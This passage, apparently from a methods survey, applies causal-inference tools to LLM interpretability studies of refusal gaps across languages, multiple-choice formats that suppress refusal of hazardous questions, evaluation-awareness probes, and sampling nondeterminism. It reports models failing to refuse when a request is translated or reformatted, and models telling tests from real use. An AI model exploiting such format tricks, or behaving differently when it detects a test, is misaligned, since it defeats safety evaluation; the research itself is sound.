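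A judge model's accuracy can also vary with the language. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, native speakers checked 320 of the judge's labels in each of five Indian languages. Their agreement with the judge (Cohen's kappa) was 0.85 to 0.91 in four languages but only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts produced most of the disagreements. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* found lower and more variable agreement in Igbo than in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that human and model labels differed by more than 5% in six of ten languages.

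Changing the judge can change the measured gap between languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) reports more refusals in African languages with its own evaluator than with a standard one, perhaps partly because its own evaluator could read longer texts without truncating them. Many researchers would not notice such a problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes multilingual studies that relied on a check of the judge made only in English, or that pooled all languages into one figure.

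### Right answers lost on the way out

Research on factual questions shows in more detail how language can affect a reply late in the model's processing. Models often answer a factual question correctly in English and wrongly in another language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compares such failures with successes, which is another natural contrast. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into words to the activations at an earlier layer. This gives a rough idea of which answer the model is closest to producing at that layer.

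When LLaMA2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers favoured "Ottawa" in English, but it wrote "Toronto" in Chinese. On average across many failures, the correct answer rose towards the top of the ranking in the middle layers, then fell below a wrong one in the last few. To test whether the last layers cause such errors, the researchers replaced them with a simple linear formula fitted to correct answers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, a smaller multilingual model. The last layers therefore cause some errors, although replacing them removed only about 15% of each model's total.

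Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, counted the two kinds of failure separately in Llama-3.2-3B. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct English answer appeared midway and was then lost. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never ranked first. They also computed the difference between mean activations on translation tasks and on factual questions. Adding this difference to the model's activations raised the share of correct English answers that became correct final answers from 39.6% to 67.7%. This is good evidence that the conversion step can fail even when the model can do the translation.

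The two studies suggest different rates of such failures, probably in part because they chose different cases. Wang, Adel and colleagues looked at questions the model had answered correctly in English, whereas Lu and colleagues counted all wrong answers, including those to questions the model may not be able to answer in any language. An average over failures can also hide a mixture of conversion errors and missing knowledge. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies for the view that inconsistent answers often come from the conversion step and not from missing knowledge, but Lu and colleagues' count supports that for only about a fifth of the errors.

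A refusal must pass through the same final layers as a fact. A model could therefore detect harm in a Swahili request and begin to form a refusal, but lose it while converting it into Swahili. The factual studies show that answers can be lost at this stage, but not how much of the refusal gap this explains.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Changing the language can also make the same mechanism look different. Requests in different languages use different tokens, some much rarer in the training data than others. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether token frequency alone affects which circuit a researcher finds.

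The researchers used a copying task in which the model reads a random sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. The task is the same whether the tokens are common or rare. They tested five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using tokens from four frequency bands and from a mixture of all four. For each combination of model and token set, they ran an automated search three times. The search removes connections that barely affect the output and keeps the rest as the circuit.

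The 75 resulting circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found in one band also helped in the others, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits. The search seems to find one of many adequate sets of connections, and token frequency influences which one it finds. The differences between bands therefore need not mean that models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms.

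Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Six of these models used separate components for the two rules, and the tests detected this. The main result still concerns a very simple task, and it does not rule out differences at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

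This weakens any direct inference from different components to different mechanisms. Kompella and Mahajan, for example, found almost no overlap between the last-layer experts associated with harm in English and those associated with harm in Indian languages. The two sets of experts may do different work, or they may be interchangeable. A researcher could test this by checking whether the experts found in English also produce refusals of the translated requests.

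### How much of the gap could be left?

Since the exclusion restriction probably fails, a researcher can ask how badly it would have to fail to change the conclusion. Call the harm signal M, and let δ be the number of points by which language lowers measured refusal through all other paths. If the effects simply add up, then

part of the gap due to M = 44 − δ.

The table shows the result for several invented values of δ. The last column also assumes that M falls by 2 units between high- and low-resource languages.

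| Effect of other paths (δ) | Points left for M | Share of the gap | Effect per unit of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 54 | 123% | 27 |
| 0 | 44 | 100% | 22 |
| 5 | 39 | 89% | 19.5 |
| 10 | 34 | 77% | 17 |
| 22 | 22 | 50% | 11 |
| 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

M therefore accounts for most of the gap unless the other paths together lower refusal by 22 points or more. Wuhrmann and colleagues found a difference of 11.7 points between German and French output. An effect of that size would leave about 32 points for M, or 73% of the gap. The figure is only a rough guide because it comes from another model doing legitimate court work. Several paths of this size would also add up to more than 22 points.

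The other paths can also raise refusal, which makes δ negative and hides part of M's effect. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English but 13.0 to 23.7% in the other languages. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such general rise, but its refusal of unsafe prompts in the same test set fell from 97.5% in English to 69.5% in Turkish. A value of δ estimated for one model may therefore have the wrong sign for another.

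### Do many languages agree?

Having many languages allows a further check, because each one can serve as a separate instrument. The Wald ratio (the fall in refusal divided by the fall in M) gives one estimate per language. If the exclusion restriction holds for all of them, and M has the same effect in each, the estimates should agree apart from chance. Economists call this an overidentification test. With invented numbers, it might produce:

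| Language | Fall in M | Fall in refusal | Estimated effect per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 points | 20 |
| B | 1.5 | 30 points | 20 |
| C | 1 | 15 points | 15 |

The disagreement shows that something is wrong with at least one language, or that M matters more in some languages than in others. It is tempting to trust A and B and discard C, but C could be the only valid instrument. Each estimate equals

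true effect of M + δ / fall in M.

The table would be exactly the same if the true effect were 15 points per unit and other paths subtracted 10 points in language A, 7.5 in B and none in C. A and B would then give the same wrong estimate because the points subtracted by other paths are proportional to the fall in M.

Real languages probably share violations in this way. Languages with less text on the web tend to need more tokens, models tend to perform worse in them, and the assistant direction is weaker, according to Yoo and colleagues. The harm signal also tends to be weaker in these languages. Adding another 20 low-resource languages could therefore make the estimates look more consistent without making them more accurate.

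Languages that don't fit this pattern are more useful. Chinese, for example, has plenty of training text, but in Qwen3-32B its assistant direction had only 0.62 similarity to the English one, the lowest of any high-resource language. If refusal in Chinese still followed the harm signal as it does in other high-resource languages, the assistant direction would be less likely to be a second path from language to refusal. A language with little training text but few tokens per word would similarly help rule out token count.

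### The dam test

A stronger test is to find cases in which the supposed path is weak and check whether the effect disappears. *Rainfall and conflict* (Sarsons, 2015) used Indian districts downstream from irrigation dams, where farmers depend less on rain and rainfall had much less effect on income. If rain caused riots only by changing incomes, it should have had much less effect on riots there too. But it predicted riots just as strongly there as elsewhere.

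This suggests that rain also affects riots by some path other than income. Friedman points out that unrest, or calm, may also spread from rain-fed districts to their neighbours with dams, which would keep rain and riots correlated in the dam districts even if rain originally affected riots only through income. He adds that Sarsons examined only rainfall in the same period as the riots, so earlier rainfall might still be a valid instrument.

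Gatti, Baylis and Crost (2021) got a different result from the same kind of test in Indonesia. In *Can Irrigation Infrastructure Mitigate the Effect of Rainfall Shocks on Conflict?*, they found that low rainfall increased conflict, and that a one-standard-deviation increase in irrigation capacity reduced this effect by about 36%. Hydropower dams, which don't water crops, did not reduce it. That makes it less likely that irrigated districts were calmer just because they were places where governments build dams. For ethnic conflict, however, they found no sign that irrigation weakened the link with rain, which agrees with Sarsons's study of riots between Hindus and Muslims. The exclusion restriction may therefore be more plausible for some outcomes than for others, and a language study that passes the test for refusal would need a separate test for honesty.

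The test assumes that dams weaken the path through income and do not affect the other paths. Duflo and Pande found in *Dams* that Indian dams also raised farm production and reduced rural poverty downstream. Richer districts may respond to rain differently in other ways, so comparing districts with and without dams does not perfectly isolate the path through income.

### Holding the harm signal fixed

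A model researcher doesn't need to find a dam, because she can set M directly. She would give the model each request in English and in translation, set M to the same value in both runs, and compare the refusal rates:

remaining effect of language = refusal in English with M = m − refusal in translation with M = m.

A remaining effect means that language also affects refusal through some path other than M. The value m has to be one at which the model could either refuse or comply. If m is very low, the model may refuse nothing in either language, and if m is very high, the model may refuse everything. In both cases, the difference between languages would be zero even if a second path existed, so it is best to try several values of m.

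The closest published result is the steering experiment by Aziz and colleagues. Both Qwen and Llama failed to refuse some requests after the researchers added the harmfulness direction, and in Llama these requests made up about half of the remaining failures. But the researchers added the same amount to every flagged request, so some translated requests may still have had a weaker signal than their English originals.

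Even a proper version of the test would assume that the chosen direction captures all of M. If the model represents harm partly in some other way, the uncaptured part will look like a second path. The test would also assume that a given value means the same in every language, which is doubtful if the level needed to trigger refusal varies. Setting M must leave the other paths undisturbed, and the judge must be equally accurate in both languages. A difference of zero could also come from two other paths that cancel out, for instance if poor comprehension lowers refusal and a general tendency to refuse unfamiliar text raises it.

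If language still affects refusals with M held fixed, the researcher can change the other paths one at a time. For example, she could keep the request in Swahili and ask for the reply in English. If this restored the missing refusals, the fault would lie in producing the reply, not in recognising the harm.

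## Can a change of format be told apart from what it comes with?

A model may refuse an open-ended question but answer the same question in multiple-choice form. As with a change of language, several things change at once. The prompt looks more like an exam, the model has fewer acceptable replies to choose from, and researchers usually score the replies differently. Crediting the whole difference to one of these changes is an error that economists call omitted-variable bias.

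Suppose an outcome depends on the supposed cause X, with effect b, and on another variable Z, with effect c. If Z rises by f on average whenever X rises by one unit, a comparison that leaves Z out gives

estimated effect of X = b + c × f.

The true effect is b and the bias is c × f, which is zero if Z has no effect on the outcome (c = 0) or doesn't change with X (f = 0). *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the bias as the difference between the estimates from a "short" regression that omits Z and a "long" regression that includes it.

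A researcher who has recorded Z can often run the long regression, but not when X and Z always change together. Studies of lying have this problem if every lie follows an instruction to lie. The only remedy is to find or create cases in which one changes without the other.

### Crossing format with context

Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, shows how large the bias can be. A model that recognises tests might behave better in them, which would make safety tests misleading. Researchers have therefore trained probes to separate activations on benchmark questions from activations on chat messages. These probes are very accurate, but they could be detecting the format rather than whether the model is being tested, because only the benchmark questions follow rigid templates.

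Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a two-by-two design, which needs prompts for every combination of format and context:

| | Test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks | Users' messages that another model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free text | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | Users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

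One probe had the usual training, on benchmark questions against chat messages (a single contrast). Another trained on all four groups, so that format no longer gave the context away (paired training). At layer 24, they classified these shares of the prompts as tests:

| Training | Test, benchmark format | Test, free text | Ordinary use, free text | Ordinary use, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
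| Single contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Subtracting one cell from another gives the effect of format with the context fixed, and of context with the format fixed, in percentage points:

| Effect on the probe's answer | Single contrast | Paired |
|---|---|---|
| Format, among tests | 98.8 − 0.0 = 98.8 | 98.5 − 100.0 = −1.5 |
| Format, in ordinary use | 94.5 − 0.0 = 94.5 | 7.2 − 0.0 = 7.2 |
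| Context, in benchmark format | 98.8 − 94.5 = 4.3 | 98.5 − 7.2 = 91.3 |
| Context, in free text | 0.0 − 0.0 = 0.0 | 100.0 − 0.0 = 100.0 |

The usual comparison, between benchmark questions and chat messages, shows a difference of 98.8 points for the single-contrast probe. Of these, 4.3 points come from context (b in the formula) and 94.5 from format (c × f).

Devbunova also had the chat messages rewritten in a formal, academic tone but without a benchmark template. The probe classified about 0% of these as tests, so it was responding to the template and not to formality. Rewriting messages into benchmark format introduced another confounder, because some of the rewrites came with an answer already filled in. The probe initially classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests, but about 94% after Devbunova removed the answers.

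The single-contrast result shows that the usual training produces a probe that detects format, but Llama might still represent context in a way this probe missed. The paired probe seems to have found such a representation, but the evidence for this is weaker. Both groups of ordinary-use prompts came from ShareGPT and neither group of tests did, so the paired probe could instead have learned to detect what people typically ask a chatbot. Its scores also come from held-out prompts of the same four kinds it was trained on, whereas the single-contrast probe was tested on two kinds that were not in its training data.

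Another reason to doubt the free-text tests is that an opening line from a dialogue gives little sign that anyone is testing the model, so classifying it as ordinary use may be reasonable. Devbunova acknowledges that some prompts are only approximations, and that the study covers one model and uses only linear probes.

### Do the models themselves go by format?

A probe might rely on format even if the model does not. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) by asking models directly whether Devbunova's prompts came from tests. In 32 runs with different models and settings, the best AUC was 0.622, where 0.5 is chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on a set of chat transcripts but 0.491 on the crossed prompts, and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

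The drop is itself confounded, since a whole conversation offers more clues than a single prompt. The scores within the crossed prompts are better evidence. Both models scored above 0.9 on tests in benchmark format and near zero on ordinary messages in the same format, as we would expect if they classified anything in that format as a test.

Nayan and colleagues argue that models represent the context internally even when their answers follow the format. They trained a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations for questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances. When they added instructions to the prompts, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUC stayed above 0.98.

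However, the additions were the same for every prompt, so they preserved any difference in wording between tests and ordinary requests. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) found that a classifier using only the words in each prompt, without any model's activations, could separate this dataset's artificial multiple-choice questions from its real users' requests with an AUC of 0.993. The probe's high score is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything beyond wording and format.

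Devbunova's crossed prompts allow a stricter test. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on other prompts and tested them on the crossed ones in ten Gemma models. The AUC was 0.63 to 0.75 at each model's best layer, but only 0.46 to 0.60 when averaged over all layers. Choosing the best of dozens of layers raises the score of even a meaningless direction. Noël measured this effect on the Situational Awareness Dataset by randomly swapping the labels before computing a direction. Scored by the distance of the AUC from 0.5, the resulting meaningless directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for four models.

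An intervention doesn't solve the problem if the direction is confounded. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along an evaluation direction at three layers. This lowered its AUC on the chat transcripts by about 0.12 and changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 points, while a random vector had much smaller effects. When they steered the opposite way, though, a random vector reduced the AUC to 0.608, almost as low as the 0.601 reached with the evaluation direction. Even the clearer result shows only that the direction affects behaviour, and if the direction mixes format with context, either could be responsible.

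Reliance on format may also vary with model size. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, but about 60% in models with around 12 billion. A model's stated reasons may not match its computation, but the difference between sizes is still a reason to be cautious about generalising from one model with 8 billion parameters.

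### The wording is a variable too

Researchers can reduce confounding by keeping the task the same and changing only the words that mark it as a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), for example, describes a probe based on 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. But many different wordings can indicate a test, and the choice of wording can itself become the omitted variable.

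Noël measured how much this choice matters by crossing six ways of presenting a task as a test with six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, keeping the text of the task identical. Each of the 36 resulting pairs of wordings gave a difference-in-means direction. Directions from the same pair, computed on different tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37.

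The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Across four sizes of the Qwen2.5 model, larger models appeared to distinguish tests better under 21 of the 36 pairs and worse under the other 15. This disagreement comes from the wordings, so adding more tasks would not resolve it. A researcher would have to use many wordings and report the results for each.

The same objection applies to research on refusal. Noël's word-based classifier also separated the harmful and harmless instructions that Arditi and colleagues used, again with an AUC of 0.993. A direction computed from those instructions may therefore reflect their wording as well as harm or refusal.

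### Refused as an open question, answered as multiple choice

*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* looks for the mechanism behind a failure that depends on format. It uses a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The researchers removed the answer options to make an open-ended version of each question, then gave both versions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

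Llama refused to answer some open-ended questions in at least six of ten attempts. When the same questions were presented as multiple choice, it almost never refused them, and it answered them correctly about as often as questions it had never refused. It therefore knew the answers it had declined to give in the open-ended format.

The two versions match in subject but differ in more than their options:

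- **Wording:** some questions made no sense without the options, so the researchers reworded 30.9% of the biology questions, 43.1% of the chemistry questions and 13.1% of the cybersecurity questions (22.6% overall).
- **Instructions:** the multiple-choice version asked for a letter and nothing else, while the open-ended version asked for an accurate answer.
- **Scoring:** an open-ended reply counted as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, and a multiple-choice reply did if the most probable next token was not an answer letter.

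Scoring alone can make a large difference. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. With multiple choice, models scored 4.8 points lower on a bias test and 19.6 points lower on a sycophancy test (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear), but 9.2 points higher on a general knowledge test. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps could come from the models' behaviour, the scoring, or both.

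The evidence from inside the models depends less on how the researchers scored whole replies. They used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction at each layer, to estimate which token the model was moving towards. In multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen, whether or not the model refused the open-ended version. For open-ended questions, the probability of a typical first word of a refusal (the study's "refusal proxy") rose gradually, starting around layer 11 in Llama and layer 16 in Qwen. In Llama, that word began 99.5% of refusals and only 1.7% of other replies.

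The researchers also computed a refusal direction from a separate set of refused and answered prompts, and measured its cosine similarity to Llama's activations at layer 11. For hazardous questions that Llama usually refused, the similarity was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended format and about 0.035 in multiple choice. The multiple-choice figure was close to the score for harmless prompts, about 0.03, and well below the score for a reference set of harmful prompts, about 0.34.

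Next, the researchers tested whether choosing a letter suppresses refusal. They ranked Llama's attention heads by how much each contributed to the answer letters, then ablated the top ten on held-out questions. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the refusal proxy rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads in the same layers barely changed either value.

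The results were weaker in Qwen. The similarity scores were close to zero in both formats, and only 67 questions were available for the comparison. Ablating the letter heads had little effect on the answer, and the refusal proxy stayed near zero, so the causal evidence from ablation comes only from Llama.

### Which part of the format matters?

The cleanest comparison in the study keeps the question and its options fixed and changes only the instructions. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the refusal proxy was about 0.5 with the options present but no instruction on answer format. Adding that instruction cut the proxy to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Adding a sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left the proxy at 0.34 to 0.52.

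The effect was the same whether the instruction came from the user or the system prompt, and it held for three wordings. Qwen also began choosing letters only when it received the instruction. Both versions had the same question and options, so neither rewording nor the presence of options can explain this drop.

This result shows which part of the prompt matters, but not what that part does inside the model. The instruction could weaken the model's recognition of harm, or its tendency to refuse once it recognises harm. It could also leave both intact and make a letter more probable than a refusal.

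### Weaker harm signal or competing outputs?

Refusal can become less likely without any change in the signal that favours it, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first word of a refusal has a weight of 5 and all other words together also have a weight of 5. The model then starts a refusal with probability 5/10, or 50%. If an instruction adds 90 to the weight of the answer letters and changes nothing else, that probability falls to 5/100, or 5%, the same drop as in the experiment.

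The head ablation is evidence of this kind of competition, since reducing the support for letters let refusal words recover. But if the proxy would be about 0.5 without the instruction, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 closes less than a tenth of the gap. This small recovery doesn't show that competition is unimportant, because the ablated heads were mostly in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter had become the likely answer, and may have reinforced a choice that earlier layers had already made.

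Behavioural evidence also points towards competition. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Choices Become Risks* that offering an explicit refusal option sharply reduced unsafe answers in several models. These models must still have been able to recognise the harm, or the option would not have helped. But besides making refusal an available answer, the option may also have strengthened the harm signal by acting as a reminder that the request could be harmful.

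The low similarity at layer 11 suggests that competition is not the whole explanation. The letter did not become the likely answer until layers 15 to 18, and a later layer can't change an earlier one while the model processes the same prompt, so something related to refusal already differed before then.

The direction in the multiple-choice study came from comparing refusals with answers, so it may mostly track the decision to refuse. It need not be the harm signal, which Zhao and colleagues found at the end of the instruction, before that decision. A more direct test of whether the model still recognises the harm would be to compute a harmfulness direction and compare the two formats along it at the end of the question.

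Cosine similarity is also an imperfect measure of a signal's strength. For an activation h and a refusal direction r of length one,

cosine similarity = (h · r) / length of h.

The score falls if the instruction adds other information that makes h longer, even if h · r, the part of h along the refusal direction, stays the same. This would explain the entire gap only if the activations were about three times as long in multiple choice, which seems unlikely. Comparing h · r in the two formats would settle the question.

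The researchers also removed the refusal direction from the multiple-choice activations, and the probabilities of the answer letters hardly changed. They concluded that the direction carries a safety signal and not the answer. But the activations were already close to those for harmless prompts, so there was little to remove. Adding the direction would better test whether a weak signal caused the missing refusals.

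A researcher could test for competition without changing the model's internals by excluding the answer letters and recalculating the probabilities of the remaining tokens. In the invented example, the chance of a refusal would return to 50%, because the refusal word had lost probability only to the letters. If the instruction had instead weakened the refusal signal, the refusal word would also have lost probability to other words, and its recalculated share would stay below 50%.

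The published averages for Llama don't settle this. With the instruction, the correct letter had about 75% of the probability and the refusal word had 5%, so the refusal word had at least a fifth of the probability that did not go to letters. Without the instruction, it had at least half. The true shares with and without the instruction could be equal or very different, depending on how much of the remaining probability went to wrong letters.

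A second two-by-two design, this time crossing two interventions, could measure both explanations together. The researcher would give Llama the multiple-choice prompt, set the refusal signal to its value in the open-ended version of the same question, and ablate the letter heads, separately and in combination:

| | Letter heads intact | Letter heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice refusal signal | Proxy under 0.01 (measured) | Proxy about 0.05 (measured) |
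| Open-ended refusal signal | High if the weak signal is the main cause | High only here if both causes matter |

If the proxy stayed low in both cells of the bottom row, either the refusal direction would be missing part of the signal or the ablation would not be removing enough of the competition. The correct letter still had a probability of about 0.65 after ablation of the ten heads, so the researcher would also need to repeat the test with the letters excluded from the output.

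## What can repeated samples of one prompt locate?

A model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply with the same prompt on the next. The runs differ only in which tokens the sampler drew, whereas a new language or answer format changes many things about a prompt at once.

Sampling one prompt repeatedly is closer to the draft lottery than any comparison between languages or formats. Titiunik objected that in most natural experiments nobody knows the probability of each possible assignment. Here a researcher can read it from the model's next-token probabilities.

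The exclusion restriction also holds for the choice of token. The model never receives the random number, so the number can affect the rest of the run only by selecting a token. If runs end in refusal more often after one token than after another, and the difference is not due to chance, the choice of token caused it.

### No difference before the first different token

If the computation is identical, the activations on a prompt are the same in every sample, whether the model refuses or complies. The model processes the whole prompt before sampling any tokens, and no position reads from later ones, so nothing the model writes can change those activations. Comparing them therefore can't show why the model refuses in some samples and complies in others.

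Suppose that a model begins its reply to some request with "I", then writes "can't" with probability 0.6 and "can" with probability 0.4. With invented numbers, and treating each word as one token, the activation along a refusal direction might be:

| Position | Run that refuses | Run that complies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Last marker token before the reply | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0 |
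| First word ("I" in both runs) | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Second word ("can't" or "can") | 4.5 | 1.2 | 3.3 |

A model's activations before the reply are the same in every sample of one prompt, so the differences between samples are zero there and would stay zero after another 10,000 samples. Zhao and colleagues found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal at two positions before the reply by comparing different prompts. Repeated samples of one prompt could not have revealed either signal.

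The earlier activations can still matter despite the zeros. The state at "I" produced the 60:40 split, and changing it might produce a 90:10 split instead. Every sample shares this state, so comparing samples can't show its effect, just as a study of men alone can't show how men's earnings differ from women's. Repeated samples can show where a run's outcome was settled, but not what made refusal likely.

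Once two samples of the same prompt diverge, their activations differ partly because their words differ. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) sampled one harmful prompt 100 times in each of three models and trained probes on activations at the first, third, fifth and tenth positions of the reply to predict whether the model would end up complying. The probes predicted this well in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. But at each of these positions the model had already sampled at least one token, so a probe may have only recognised a typical opening word of a refusal. A stricter test would train the probe on replies with some opening words and test it on replies with different ones.

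### Different answers at temperature zero

The zeros in the example assume that the computer does exactly the same arithmetic in every run. Often it doesn't, and answers can then differ even under greedy decoding. (Researchers also call this a temperature of zero, after the setting that controls how readily the sampler picks less probable tokens.)

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when it received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight gave it as New York City.

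This can happen because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of additions inside the model. When the lab made the order independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this method took 42 to 55 seconds for work that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch size as the largest cause and describes a similar fix for another program that runs language models.

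*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) compared greedy answers across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Token probabilities varied slightly even before the texts diverged. In one case, the top two tokens had probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run but 46.64% and 46.65% in another, which reversed their order. Computing with 32 bits per number instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation.

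A researcher who samples from an ordinary server may therefore find tiny differences in the activations on the prompt. These could tip a near tie between two tokens, but so could almost any other small disturbance, so they are weak evidence about how the model refuses. Unlike the sampler's draws, the differences also have no known probabilities, because they depend on how many other people are using the server.

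Fixing the random seed doesn't remove these numerical differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed makes the sampler's draws repeatable, but the arithmetic is repeatable only if the computation doesn't depend on the batch. Another solution is to process the prompt once, store the activations and start every sample from them.

### Does the reasoning affect the decision?

An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying in its first few words. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, so sampling has hundreds of chances to change the outcome. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) used repeated samples to find when these models settle on refusal.

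They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five existing test sets. For the first experiment they added 500 borderline prompts, because some models refused most of the original ones. Each of four models wrote five independent reasoning traces per prompt, then five answers per trace, for up to 25 answers to each prompt. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four, also scored every answer, including its own, without seeing the trace. Scores ranged from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

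If the trace had no influence, answers that shared a trace would vary about as much as answers to the prompt in general. If the trace settled the matter, they would agree. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured the variation by the standard deviation of the scores, averaged over prompts:

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation given the prompt | Standard deviation given the prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
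| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The variation fell in every model, and in GPT-OSS-20B it almost vanished. The sampler assigned the traces at random, so any real difference in outcomes between traces of the same prompt must be caused by the traces.

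However, some of the fall would occur even if the traces had no effect. Suppose that five traces produce five answers each, and that one of the 25 answers scores 1 while the rest score 0. The standard deviation of all 25 is about 0.20. The trace that produced the odd answer has a standard deviation of 0.40 and the other four have 0, so the average within traces is 0.08, which is about 60% lower.

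Chance could therefore explain part of the 38 to 49% falls in the first three models, but not the 93% fall in GPT-OSS-20B. Individual prompts provide evidence that doesn't depend on these averages. Yamaguchi and colleagues list six prompts, three each for the Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, for which they sampled ten answers per trace. Every trace had an average score of either 0 or at least 0.95, and every prompt had traces of both kinds. They chose these prompts because the trace seemed decisive, but such close agreement within traces would be extremely unlikely if the trace made no difference.

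This result shows that the trace matters, but it doesn't identify which part. In the published examples, GPT-OSS-20B's traces for refused requests include a statement that the model must refuse, so the decision is largely made before the answer begins.

### Where in the reasoning does the outcome settle?

To find where in a trace the outcome settles, Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose scores varied widely overall (a standard deviation of at least 0.43) but hardly at all within a trace (0.03 or less). They randomly chose 32 of these prompts for the Llama model and 32 for GPT-OSS-20B. They cut each trace after its first sentence, then after its second, and so on, and had the model write the rest ten times from each point. The outcome has settled once all ten continuations end the same way.

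In the Llama model the variation dropped sharply near the start of the trace, often after a single sentence, while in GPT-OSS-20B it fell gradually throughout. The Llama model was distilled, meaning its developers trained it to imitate a larger model's outputs, whereas GPT-OSS-20B had explicit training in reasoning about safety rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. They also point out that the two models differ in size, so this comparison can't show that distillation is responsible for the difference.

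Next, they tested the Llama model's opening sentences by sampling 15 continuations from each. For one request, two openings that restated it in similar words led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same two openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. Of the 28 openings that the paper lists for six prompts, six were not decisive, with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8 in the Llama model.

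The gradual decline in GPT-OSS-20B is harder to interpret. An average over 32 prompts can fall smoothly even if every trace has one abrupt turning point, provided that these points come at different places. Some individual traces also showed gradual changes, but ten continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true refusal rate at some point in a trace is p and the researcher samples n continuations, the standard error is

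√(p × (1 − p) / n).

For a rate of 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points with ten continuations and 5 points with 100. Moderate ups and downs between sentences could be noise, and noise could also make one sharp change look like several smaller ones.

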